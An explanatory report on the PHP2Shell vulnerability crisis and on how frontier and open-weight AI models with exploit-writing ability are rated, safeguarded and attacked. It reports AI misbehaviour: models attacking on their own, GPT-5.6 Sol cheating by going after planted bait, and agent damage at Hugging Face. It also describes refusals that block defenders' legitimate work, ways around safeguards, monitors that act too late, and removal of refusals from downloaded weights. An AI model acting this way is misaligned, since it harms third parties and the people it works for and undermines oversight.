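In October 2026, website owners had to race attackers to repair PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in.

### A weakness that PHP's developers half knew

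PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. If a request reached the limit while PHP was still setting up its internal data, PHP stopped partway and later treated the half-finished data as complete, which corrupted memory. In the second flaw, a similar interruption could leave PHP pointing to memory that had belonged to one visitor's request, and the next request would use whatever was there.

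A developer working for the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking old programs or requiring changes to many extensions. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) admits that the security team, which decided by consensus, for months kept starting and stopping work on a repair.

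On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take over a server through this weakness. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz sent its own report on August 24. Repairing the weakness then became the foundation's top priority. Wiz's researchers say in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) that building an exploit had been at the limit of what people could do, and that AI models made it much easier. But the consultant Daniel Card says in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person at Calif chose where to look and built on a similar bug from 2004. So for the memory problem, the models' main contribution was to prove that a known weakness was dangerous.

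### The leak and the patch

The PHP team planned to release the patch on October 22 and had already given the code privately to companies that distribute PHP, so that all users could update at the same time. At about 15:00 UTC on October 20, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that the people who posted them included a consultant whose contact had said there was no embargo.

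The numbers included no technical details, but the team brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour after the team announced the change, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. Calif deleted the video, but copies spread and helped others investigate the attack, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026).

At 07:41 on October 21, Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, released repaired versions of PHP more than six hours before the agreed time. Its co-founder, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision and said Chainguard had published the repair for everyone, not just its customers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now analyse the repair while most users still had no patch to install.

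By then people were already scanning for vulnerable servers. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* dates the first request from a tool named after the flaws to 03:59 that morning. When the official patch came out at 14:00, people had used such tools from more than 100 internet addresses. Not all of them were hostile, since senders labeled about a third of the traffic Fastly recorded up to midday on October 22 as defensive.

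Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21 (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among the organisations that temporarily limited access (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice about the flaws. Britain's NCSC had told organisations to consider disconnecting any system they could not repair immediately.

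### What attackers achieved

TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* reports that Cloudflare counted thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the patch and hundreds of thousands within two hours of disclosure. The total later reached the millions. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon also found an attempted attack on one of its decoys from October 17. That was three days before the leak, so somebody may have found the flaw independently, which is plausible because three research teams had found it within about five weeks.

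The first confirmed break-in, on October 24, hit a decoy, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*. Two days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* described 35 successful attacks on decoys run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity. Karimi had deliberately made the decoys easy to attack, so the attacks showed that the exploits could work but not that they would work elsewhere. At that point nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, had just withdrawn its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

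Attackers had already broken into 25 firewall and management servers made by Palo Alto Networks on October 23 and 24. The security company Dream uncovered the campaign, and Unit 42 confirmed it on October 29. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that the attackers combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in the Linux kernel to gain full control in under 15 minutes. Three of the servers belonged to a network affiliated with the US government, where the attackers then reached the system that manages user accounts. Dream suspects a Chinese state group, partly because of the choice of targets.

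About three weeks after the patch, Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on Palo Alto firewalls. Kevin Beaumont had predicted "a mass of incidents" on the first day, but that had not happened.

Quick repairs, closed websites and filters that block known attacks all helped, but they can't be the whole explanation. Three days after the release, 48 percent of PHP sites had still not installed the patch, according to a Nikkei report that 吉政 cites in *PHPの脆弱性対応の舞台裏、今後選ばれる技術の条件とは*, so attackers had plenty of targets left. The difficulty of the exploit probably mattered more. The exploit depends on how the target's copy of PHP arranges its memory, and websites run many differently built copies. An attacker who tries to work out the arrangement remotely usually crashes the program. The Palo Alto attackers got around this by obtaining the firewalls' software and working out the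 memory arrangement of nine versions in a laboratory. One exploit could then work on every firewall with the same version.

Most people who tried to copy the attack lacked that expertise. Christiaan Beek of the security company Rapid7 says many of the exploits in circulation were clearly AI-generated, by people who did not know enough to make them work. PHP's security team found no working exploit among the first samples. But Dan Guido, head of the security firm Trail of Bits, says his company now has an unpublished exploit that works against normal server settings with the usual protections on. On October 21, nobody could know whether criminals would have a working exploit by the weekend, so the websites that closed for a day took a reasonable precaution, even if it later looked excessive.

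The count of break-ins may also be too low. Wiz showed that one form of the attack could read passwords and keys from a server's memory without running any commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that this kind of theft leaves no malicious program for investigators to find.

### How attackers use a patch

For example, an attacker who compares the online shop's old and new code sees that only the new code checks whose invoice a visitor is requesting. The attacker then works out which request reaches that code and tries it on an old copy. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that even the title of a change can reveal a flaw, so maintainers should not put repairs in public code before the release. Keeping the source private offers limited protection, because specialised tools can also compare finished programs. Chainguard's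 early release therefore mattered even though it contained only built software.

Comparing the two versions takes little time. Turning the difference into a working exploit used to take an expert days or weeks, and AI can speed up that step. An N-day suits an agent better than a zero-day because the patch narrows the search to a few lines. The agent can also test its attempts against both versions, as ExploitBench does.

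Carlini and colleagues tested this with Mythos Preview in their April study. They gave the model 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel and asked it to pick out those that looked exploitable. It chose 40. They asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half of these attempts succeeded, which means at least 21 of the original 100 flaws led to working exploits. An attacker needs only one exploit that works on the target, so a high success rate across all published flaws isn't necessary.

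The experiment may overstate how quickly a model could exploit a new patch. These flaws were already public, so Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the published walkthroughs. Some of the exploits also needed permissions that not every Linux system gives its users. All of them required an account on the machine, whereas PHP2Shell worked from the outside.

An exploit of this kind becomes dangerous when an attacker combines it with another way in, as the attackers did with Palo Alto's firewalls. They used Fragnesia, a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Infosecurity Magazine's *Palo Alto Fixes Fragnesia Kernel Bug Chained With PHP2Shell in Firewall Attacks* reports that Palo Alto Networks published its advisory with fixes on November 25, a month after the attacks. The company says attackers could reach Fragnesia on its firewalls only through PHP2Shell, which may explain why the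 fix had seemed less urgent.

### The days of exposure

Attackers have become faster and defenders slower. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* reports that the average time to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to about seven in 2025. The article attributes this fall to two different industry reports, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the NCSC also said in 2025 that exploitation takes days. Such averages normally include only the flaws that attackers exploit, which are a minority. The same article cites the 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, which found that the median time organisations took to finish installing a patch rose from 32 to 43 days over the latest year.

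Suppose a patch comes out on March 1 and attackers begin using the flaw on March 8. A company that takes the median 43 days to install the patch finishes on April 13, after 36 days of exposure. The first known PHP2Shell break-ins came two days after the patch. The same company would have finished on December 3, 41 days after those break-ins. Installing the patch in 30 days would still have left it exposed for four weeks, and it would have had to finish within two days to avoid exposure altogether.

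A patched server can also become exposed again. In November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that could again let attackers run commands on a server. Owners who had promptly installed October's patch had another flaw to deal with a month later.

### Faster repair and its costs

In December 2026, after the Zero Energy tests, the NCSC's Peter Haigh urged organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days". He also told them to remove internet access from systems that do not need it and to take offline old equipment they cannot scan, patch or monitor properly. Haigh acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine that none of this advice was new.

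A well-prepared company can install a patch within hours. The Czech hosting company Webglobe updated the supported versions of PHP on its 1,200 servers in about three hours, briefly interrupting its customers' websites. But a hurried patch can itself cause an outage, as reportedly happened at the NSA in November. The PHP2Shell repair also changed how some programs behave. OVHcloud's *php2shell* warns that when a script exceeds its memory limit, it now stops before running its final clean-up steps. A program that relies on those steps to save data or release a file could fail in a way that a quick test would miss.

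Automatic updates save a small organisation the hours it would lose before anyone noticed the announcement, but the owner has to trust every new version. On the day PHP released its patch, someone published a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to AI models. The malicious version stole passwords and keys from the machines that ran it. A computer set to install every update immediately would have installed this one too. Large companies can limit the risk by updating a few machines first and watching them for an hour or two, but a council with one web server has no spare machine to test on.

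Jasper Chik argues in *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell* that a public website can't stay offline for long without losing its purpose, and recommends filtering its traffic while staff test the patch. Chik works for Akamai, which sells such filters, but the point is sound. Management pages can be taken off the public internet because only administrators use them. The attack on Palo Alto's firewalls required a management page that outsiders could reach, and Unit 42 says only about 0.02 percent of the company's customer devices were exposed in this way and affected. Closing these pages to outsiders is less convenient for administrators, who then have to connect through a company network first, but it would have stopped the most serious PHP2Shell campaign known so far.

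Old software is the hardest part of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that nearly 73 percent of PHP installations were running versions well past the end of their support. Owners often have a reason to keep them. *php2shell PHP Flaw*, from the hosting company hosting.com, notes that newer versions can break website designs and add-ons written for older ones. Some hosts therefore patch the old versions themselves, as OVHcloud did for eight versions that had received no official fix. These patches protect a large host's customers but also make it easier for them to put off replacing the software. They do not protect routers, cameras and other devices that contain PHP but no longer receive updates from their makers. The only complete remedy for those devices is to disconnect or replace them, and many owners do not know that their devices contain PHP.

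## GPT-6 Astra and the safeguards on its release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, seven weeks before the PHP patch. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The company first published this set of rules in 2023 to decide how much protection a model needs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, was rated High, one level lower. Astra's release tests whether a company can sell a model it considers this dangerous while keeping the dangerous skills from most customers.

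OpenAI first warned about Astra on August 7, when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating and was pausing any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defenders, got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to follow within days.

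### What Critical means

A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. A model that could break into most browsers and operating systems but needed a person to run the rest of an intrusion would meet only the first condition. A model could meet the second without exploiting any unknown flaws, for example by taking over a well-defended bank through an unusual combination of stolen passwords and careless settings.

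Most of the evidence OpenAI published concerns the first condition. On ExploitBench, the test with 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. The score counts the best result from five attempts, so Astra gained full control at least once in every task, though not always through the intended flaw. Researchers reported in May that Mythos Preview had succeeded on 21 of the 41 tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra's score may be too high, because it may have learned about the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that.

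OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 severe V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra gained full control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, using far less text. During the test, it also found and exploited two zero-days, which it could not have memorised from a published account.

Both tests cover one component of one browser, and the model normally starts from a known flaw. Two other tests, supervised by OpenAI's security experts, match the wording of the threshold more closely. The experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, common debugging tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and asked it to break in. They watched for safety and checked the results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

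Astra's first working attack on the browser took 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a prepared file, Astra's code escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model combined several flaws to do this, but the company's system card reports that it finished the attack with one.

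OpenAI writes that the targets included the browser and the kernel, but it gives no results for any others, and two targets are hardly "many". The rating therefore depends on a judgement about how far these successes generalise, and the line between High and Critical can be hard to draw. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model that the company had used to find a pair of flaws that allow an escape from V8's memory sandbox and a chain that gives an untrusted app extra rights on a popular mobile operating system. OpenAI rated that model only High. If it was too quick to rate Astra Critical, the mistake was on the safe side, because the rating brings stronger safeguards.

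Evidence for the second condition was weaker in September. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27 percent. Those scenarios require planning and recovery from mistakes, but not necessarily a new strategy against a hardened target. Stronger evidence came in December, when AISI reported that Astra had solved Zero Energy in every run it completed, though Astra started inside the network.

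### Why Irregular saw no success on hardened targets

Irregular also tested Astra for OpenAI and reached a more modest conclusion. Its FrontierCyber test has 226 tasks on real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws or prepared route to the goal. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's zero-days affected browsers, phones and databases, and one let an outsider read and change data in a widely used cloud database without logging in. But Astra did not solve most of the tasks that Irregular ranks as Medium or Hard, or any of the seven that it ranks as Elite. Irregular writes that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

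Irregular's results may differ from OpenAI's because the targets were different. In one of Irregular's tasks, Astra took control of a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's content sandbox was off, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to get past it. OpenAI's experts report that Astra escaped the sandbox of a finished browser. Neither company has named the products, so outsiders cannot tell whether Irregular's Elite systems are better protected than the ones OpenAI chose.

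The test conditions also differed. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours at a very high reasoning setting, with dozens of helpers and access to the web, while Irregular kept its test environments off the public internet. A model that needs that much time and parallel searching to defeat a browser could easily fail under tighter conditions.

Seven tasks are also too few for Irregular's result to rule out occasional success against such targets, though it does rule out reliable success. If Astra could solve a third of all tasks of this difficulty, and the tasks were independent, it would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time. If it could solve a tenth, it would fail all seven nearly half the time.

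Occasional success is enough to meet the first condition, provided it extends to many systems. It is also enough for an attacker who can keep trying. OpenAI was therefore right to plan its safeguards around what Astra can do at its best. Irregular's success rates are more useful to a hospital that wants to know how likely an attack on its own systems is to succeed.

### The safeguards, layer by layer

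OpenAI had to guard against criminals misusing Astra and against Astra attacking something on its own, as other models did in July. The worst cases of misuse that OpenAI considers are an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions. No single safeguard can reliably prevent these, so OpenAI layers several.

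For the innermost layer of safeguards, OpenAI trains Astra to refuse forbidden requests, including disguised ones. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison favours Astra, because OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts to get past earlier GPT models. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so recognising familiar tricks can't fully explain Astra's score.

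The remaining 8.5 percent matters because a patient attacker can keep trying, so refusals only slow the attacker down. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, which is a simplification, ten attempts would have a 59 percent chance of producing at least one success.

The next layer is a set of classifiers, some of which monitor patterns of activity inside Astra while it writes. If the patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system holds back the text until a separate check decides whether to block it. Two other programs read the conversation. A fast one picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower one reasons about OpenAI's rules to decide whether the answer is too dangerous to deliver. This layer is deliberately stricter than the model. For customers without special access, it blocks exploits that chain several flaws together and large-scale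 searches for flaws.

For accounts that OpenAI judges to be a higher risk, Astra also applies more cautious rules and refuses most dual-use requests, and the monitors take in more context than usual. The extra context helps because an attacker can split the work into requests that each look like ordinary administration, such as a network scanner on Monday, help with an error message on Tuesday and a script that tests logins on Wednesday.

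Some misuse is discovered only after it happens. Automated systems, and in some cases people, review accounts that repeatedly try to chain exploits or search for flaws on a large scale. OpenAI can then restrict, suspend or ban the account. A ban does not undo a break-in, as the GTG-1002 case showed, but it prevents the account from getting further help. Companies that build their own services on Astra can attach a user identifier to each request, which lets OpenAI block one abuser without blocking the whole service.

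Vetted defenders face fewer of these barriers. Daybreak Blue gives them OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds specialised cyber models for authorised exploit work and security testing. Astra completed 2.4 percent of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, meaning simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the share rose from 7.4 to 76.9 percent. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5 percent of a separate set of more aggressive requests, such as ones for exploit chains or ways around a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95 percent of them.

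OpenAI relies first on training to prevent attacks that nobody requested. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed bait in the surrounding systems to catch models that cheat instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the bait in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. As a backup, a monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions during tool use and can pause or end a task. OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes, because the monitor runs alongside the agent rather than checking actions in advance.

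### How far the layers multiply

Safeguards used together can stop more harmful requests than any one of them alone, because each can catch some of what the others miss. Suppose, using invented rates, that trained refusals miss 10 percent of harmful requests, classifiers miss 10 percent and account checks miss 20 percent. Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 would get past the refusals, 10 of those would get past the classifiers, and 2 of those would get past the account checks, so the three safeguards together would stop 99.8 percent.

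This calculation assumes that a request that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the next. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 requests come from an attacker who poses convincingly as a penetration tester. The refusals miss exactly those 100, and so do the classifiers, which process the same text. If the attacker also passes the account checks, all 100 requests get through, 50 times as many as before, although each layer still has the same miss rate.

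Attackers have disguised their work as security testing. GTG-1002 described its campaign to Claude this way, and the FBI found that DeepSeek's models accepted the same description from users of ARTEX. Layers of safeguards are less likely to fail in the same way when they rely on different evidence. Refusals and classifiers both depend on the conversation, which an attacker can reword, whereas an account's history is harder to change. OpenAI says that for biology it trains the refusals separately from the classifiers to make their errors less alike.

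Tests of the whole system are therefore more informative than the refusal rate. OpenAI attacked Astra with all its safeguards in place. The methods it already knew for getting around them, and systematic variations on those methods, produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. A search for new methods found some that got the system to help with exploits, and OpenAI took measures against them. Four outside firms could see which layer had blocked each attempt, but found no method serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI expects that some general method of getting around the safeguards will exist for any model of this type, and aims to make finding one slow and expensive.

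### One model as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. It began doing so in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *System Card* (2026) and launch coverage reproduced on longform.social. The latest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable is broadly available but has classifiers that block penetration testing and exploit writing, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

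When Fable's classifiers block a cyber request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This makes false alarms less disruptive. A web developer whose harmless question about a login page sets off the classifier can still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The fallback is of little help to a defender who needs the newer model's skill. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* notes that companies using the model through its programming interface have to set up the fallback themselves.

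Anthropic's approach differs less from OpenAI's than the two names suggest, since Daybreak Blue also changes the safeguards and not the model. But Anthropic's labels make it clearer what a customer is buying. OpenAI can treat an Astra customer differently when it changes its assessment of the account.

Mythos 5.2 is capable enough for the restriction to matter. In a test on 1,829 published flaws, it rediscovered 89.6 percent, while Opus 5.5 without safeguards rediscovered 81.3 percent. Anthropic also lists CyScenarioBench scores of 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies' models were tested on different tasks, so the scores can't be used to tell which is stronger.

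Anthropic has also made Fable's safeguards more selective. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model is just as well protected. If both statements are correct and the requests were similar, more than half of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked did not need to be blocked.

Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner. The scanner limits them to finding flaws in code and tracking their repair, so Anthropic can rely less on knowing who the customer is. This suits a company that only wants its own programs checked, but not one that needs to test a live network.

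### What the safeguards cost

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models. Hugging Face's trouble during the July attack was an extreme case, but refusals also affect routine work. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the standard version refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which help maintainers verify reported flaws. A volunteer maintainer without special access may therefore be unable to use Astra to check a report written by an AI model.

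Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the safeguards on the company's public models as conservative and says they block most cyber work. Customers can still use those models to review code, patch known problems, look for flaws in code they own and sort security alerts. These are probably the most useful tasks for a small organisation, so the safeguards affect researchers and professional testers more.

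OpenAI warns that the safeguards may also slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks that do not seem related to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the company's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If a program is calling Astra through the programming interface, the task ends, which could leave a bank's overnight job, for example, half finished.

A harder problem is that OpenAI judges its own product. It wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Internal safety advisers made a recommendation, the company's leaders made the decision, and the full report behind it is confidential because it could help attackers. OpenAI was also under clear commercial pressure. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that even a staggered release frustrated users,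 and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and promised wider access soon.

OpenAI did delay parts of Astra's development before the release, and Fortune (2026) reports that it had paused the training of new models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It also published unfavorable results, including Irregular's and the new ways around its safeguards. Still, the decision to release Astra was not independent, because Irregular and the four outside firms could report problems but could not stop the release.

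Governments do have that power, and the US had already used it against Anthropic. Within weeks of Fable 5's launch in June, the government imposed export controls because someone had found a way past the model's safeguards, and customers lost access. Access returned at the start of July, according to Ticong (2026) in *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The episode shows that a company can be wrong about its own safeguards and that an outside authority can make it repair them. But the government acted only after the release, and the 99 percent figure covers only one technique.

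### Access by identity

The argument for basing access on identity is that defenders and attackers can make the same request, and a classifier cannot tell them apart by the wording alone. An identity check adds information about who is asking. GTG-1002 only had to claim to be testing security, but an applicant to one of these programmes has to support that claim.

Verifying identity also makes users accountable. If a verified user attacks someone, the company has their name and can withdraw access or pass the records to the police. OpenAI asks Daybreak users for legal declarations as well as proof of identity. Because vetted users risk these consequences, the company can give them much stronger tools than it could safely give anonymous customers, as in the rise from 2.4 to 92 percent for proof-of-concept exploits.

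However, an identity can be false or stolen. North Koreans got programming jobs at Western companies under invented names, and employers have more opportunity to check a person than an AI company does. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters stole thousands of login tokens. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. Since September it has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that a remote thief cannot copy. The key protects the login, but it does not stop an intruder who is already on a member's computer or an honest applicant who later becomes dishonest.

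Both companies therefore still restrict what approved users can do. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's Red Team Access blocks users from deploying ransomware or running tests on high-risk safety systems, and that Anthropic keeps users' data to monitor for misuse. Keeping this data creates a risk, because a security firm's conversations with the model may describe unpatched flaws. Anthropic is testing a system that lets companies keep these records on their own infrastructure.

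Identity checks are also unfair to people who lack the right credentials, and in effect they let Anthropic and OpenAI, two American companies, decide who counts as a defender. Unlike an established security firm, a talented student or self-taught researcher may have little evidence of their work to show. Anthropic bars individuals from Red Team Access, while OpenAI accepts approved individuals in both Daybreak tiers. OpenAI is also restricting access in countries it considers high-risk, where hospitals and banks need defending too.

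These objections are good reasons to publish the criteria and let rejected applicants appeal, but not to give anonymous users access to exploit writing. The wait for approval is a more practical weakness. Anthropic aims to answer applications for Defense Access within a few days, and reviews for Red Team Access may take a few weeks. OpenAI's agents did nearly all their damage at Hugging Face in five days, so an organisation that first applies when it discovers an intruder may not get an answer until after the intruder has left.

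## Kimi K3 and models that anyone can download

OpenAI and Anthropic can vet the users of Astra and Mythos because they run these models on computers they control. The companies can check each request and answer, tighten their classifiers, ban an account or withdraw the model. Customers never receive the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and from then on anyone can run the model without the developer's permission. The Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026.

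UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, so a developer cannot impose them on someone who runs a downloaded copy. Training builds refusals into the weights, so a downloaded copy includes them. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and removing the refusals is often easy.

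The developer also can't correct a mistake in copies that people have already downloaded. After someone got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic added a classifier that covered every customer. But if Moonshot publishes a more cautious version of K3, an attacker can keep using the old files.

Someone who downloads K3 may not be able to run it. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up needs at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Many users will therefore rent K3 from a hosting company. The host can add its own safeguards, but a customer who dislikes them can look for another host.

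### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Moonshot opened K3 to customers on July 16, before it published the weights. A week later, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their usual tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, such as reproducing a crash. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, scored 24 percent. K3 didn't get full control in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models got it in 20 on average.

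K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, one more than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. K3 can therefore attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it access, which only closed models had been able to do before.

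K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in these tests. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure the models' full ability. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the tests therefore compared K3 with versions of the closed models that customers don't get. A criminal can use nearly all of K3's ability but has to get past several layers of safeguards to do the same with a closed model, so the gap in the ability available to criminals is smaller than the gap in test scores.

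Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed. A licence may restrain companies that fear a lawsuit, but it offers little protection against criminals.

### GLM-5.3 a month later

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to develop exploits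 was more than double its predecessor's.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference too small to rank the two. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that let a malicious web page read any file on the visitor's computer. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 free to download less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public.

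*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic's researchers also altered GLM-5.3's weights so that it refused less but could still do most of its normal work. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 accepted every offensive task in its tests.

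In those tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test. GLM-5.3 was thus much closer to the best closed models at writing single exploits than at carrying out a whole intrusion.

### How to measure the delay

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high on a chosen test, then counting the time between the two releases. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, uses a fixed version of a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so that scores from different years remain comparable.

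HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives Raschka's results. Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no better open-weight model had appeared, so the delay had grown to 93 days. The size of the delay therefore depends partly on the day it is measured. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

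Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several cybersecurity tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI and CAISI had both found GLM-5.2 comparable to older closed models. The table gives the main estimates from 2026.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Subject of the tests | Delay |
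|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
| CAISI, September | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
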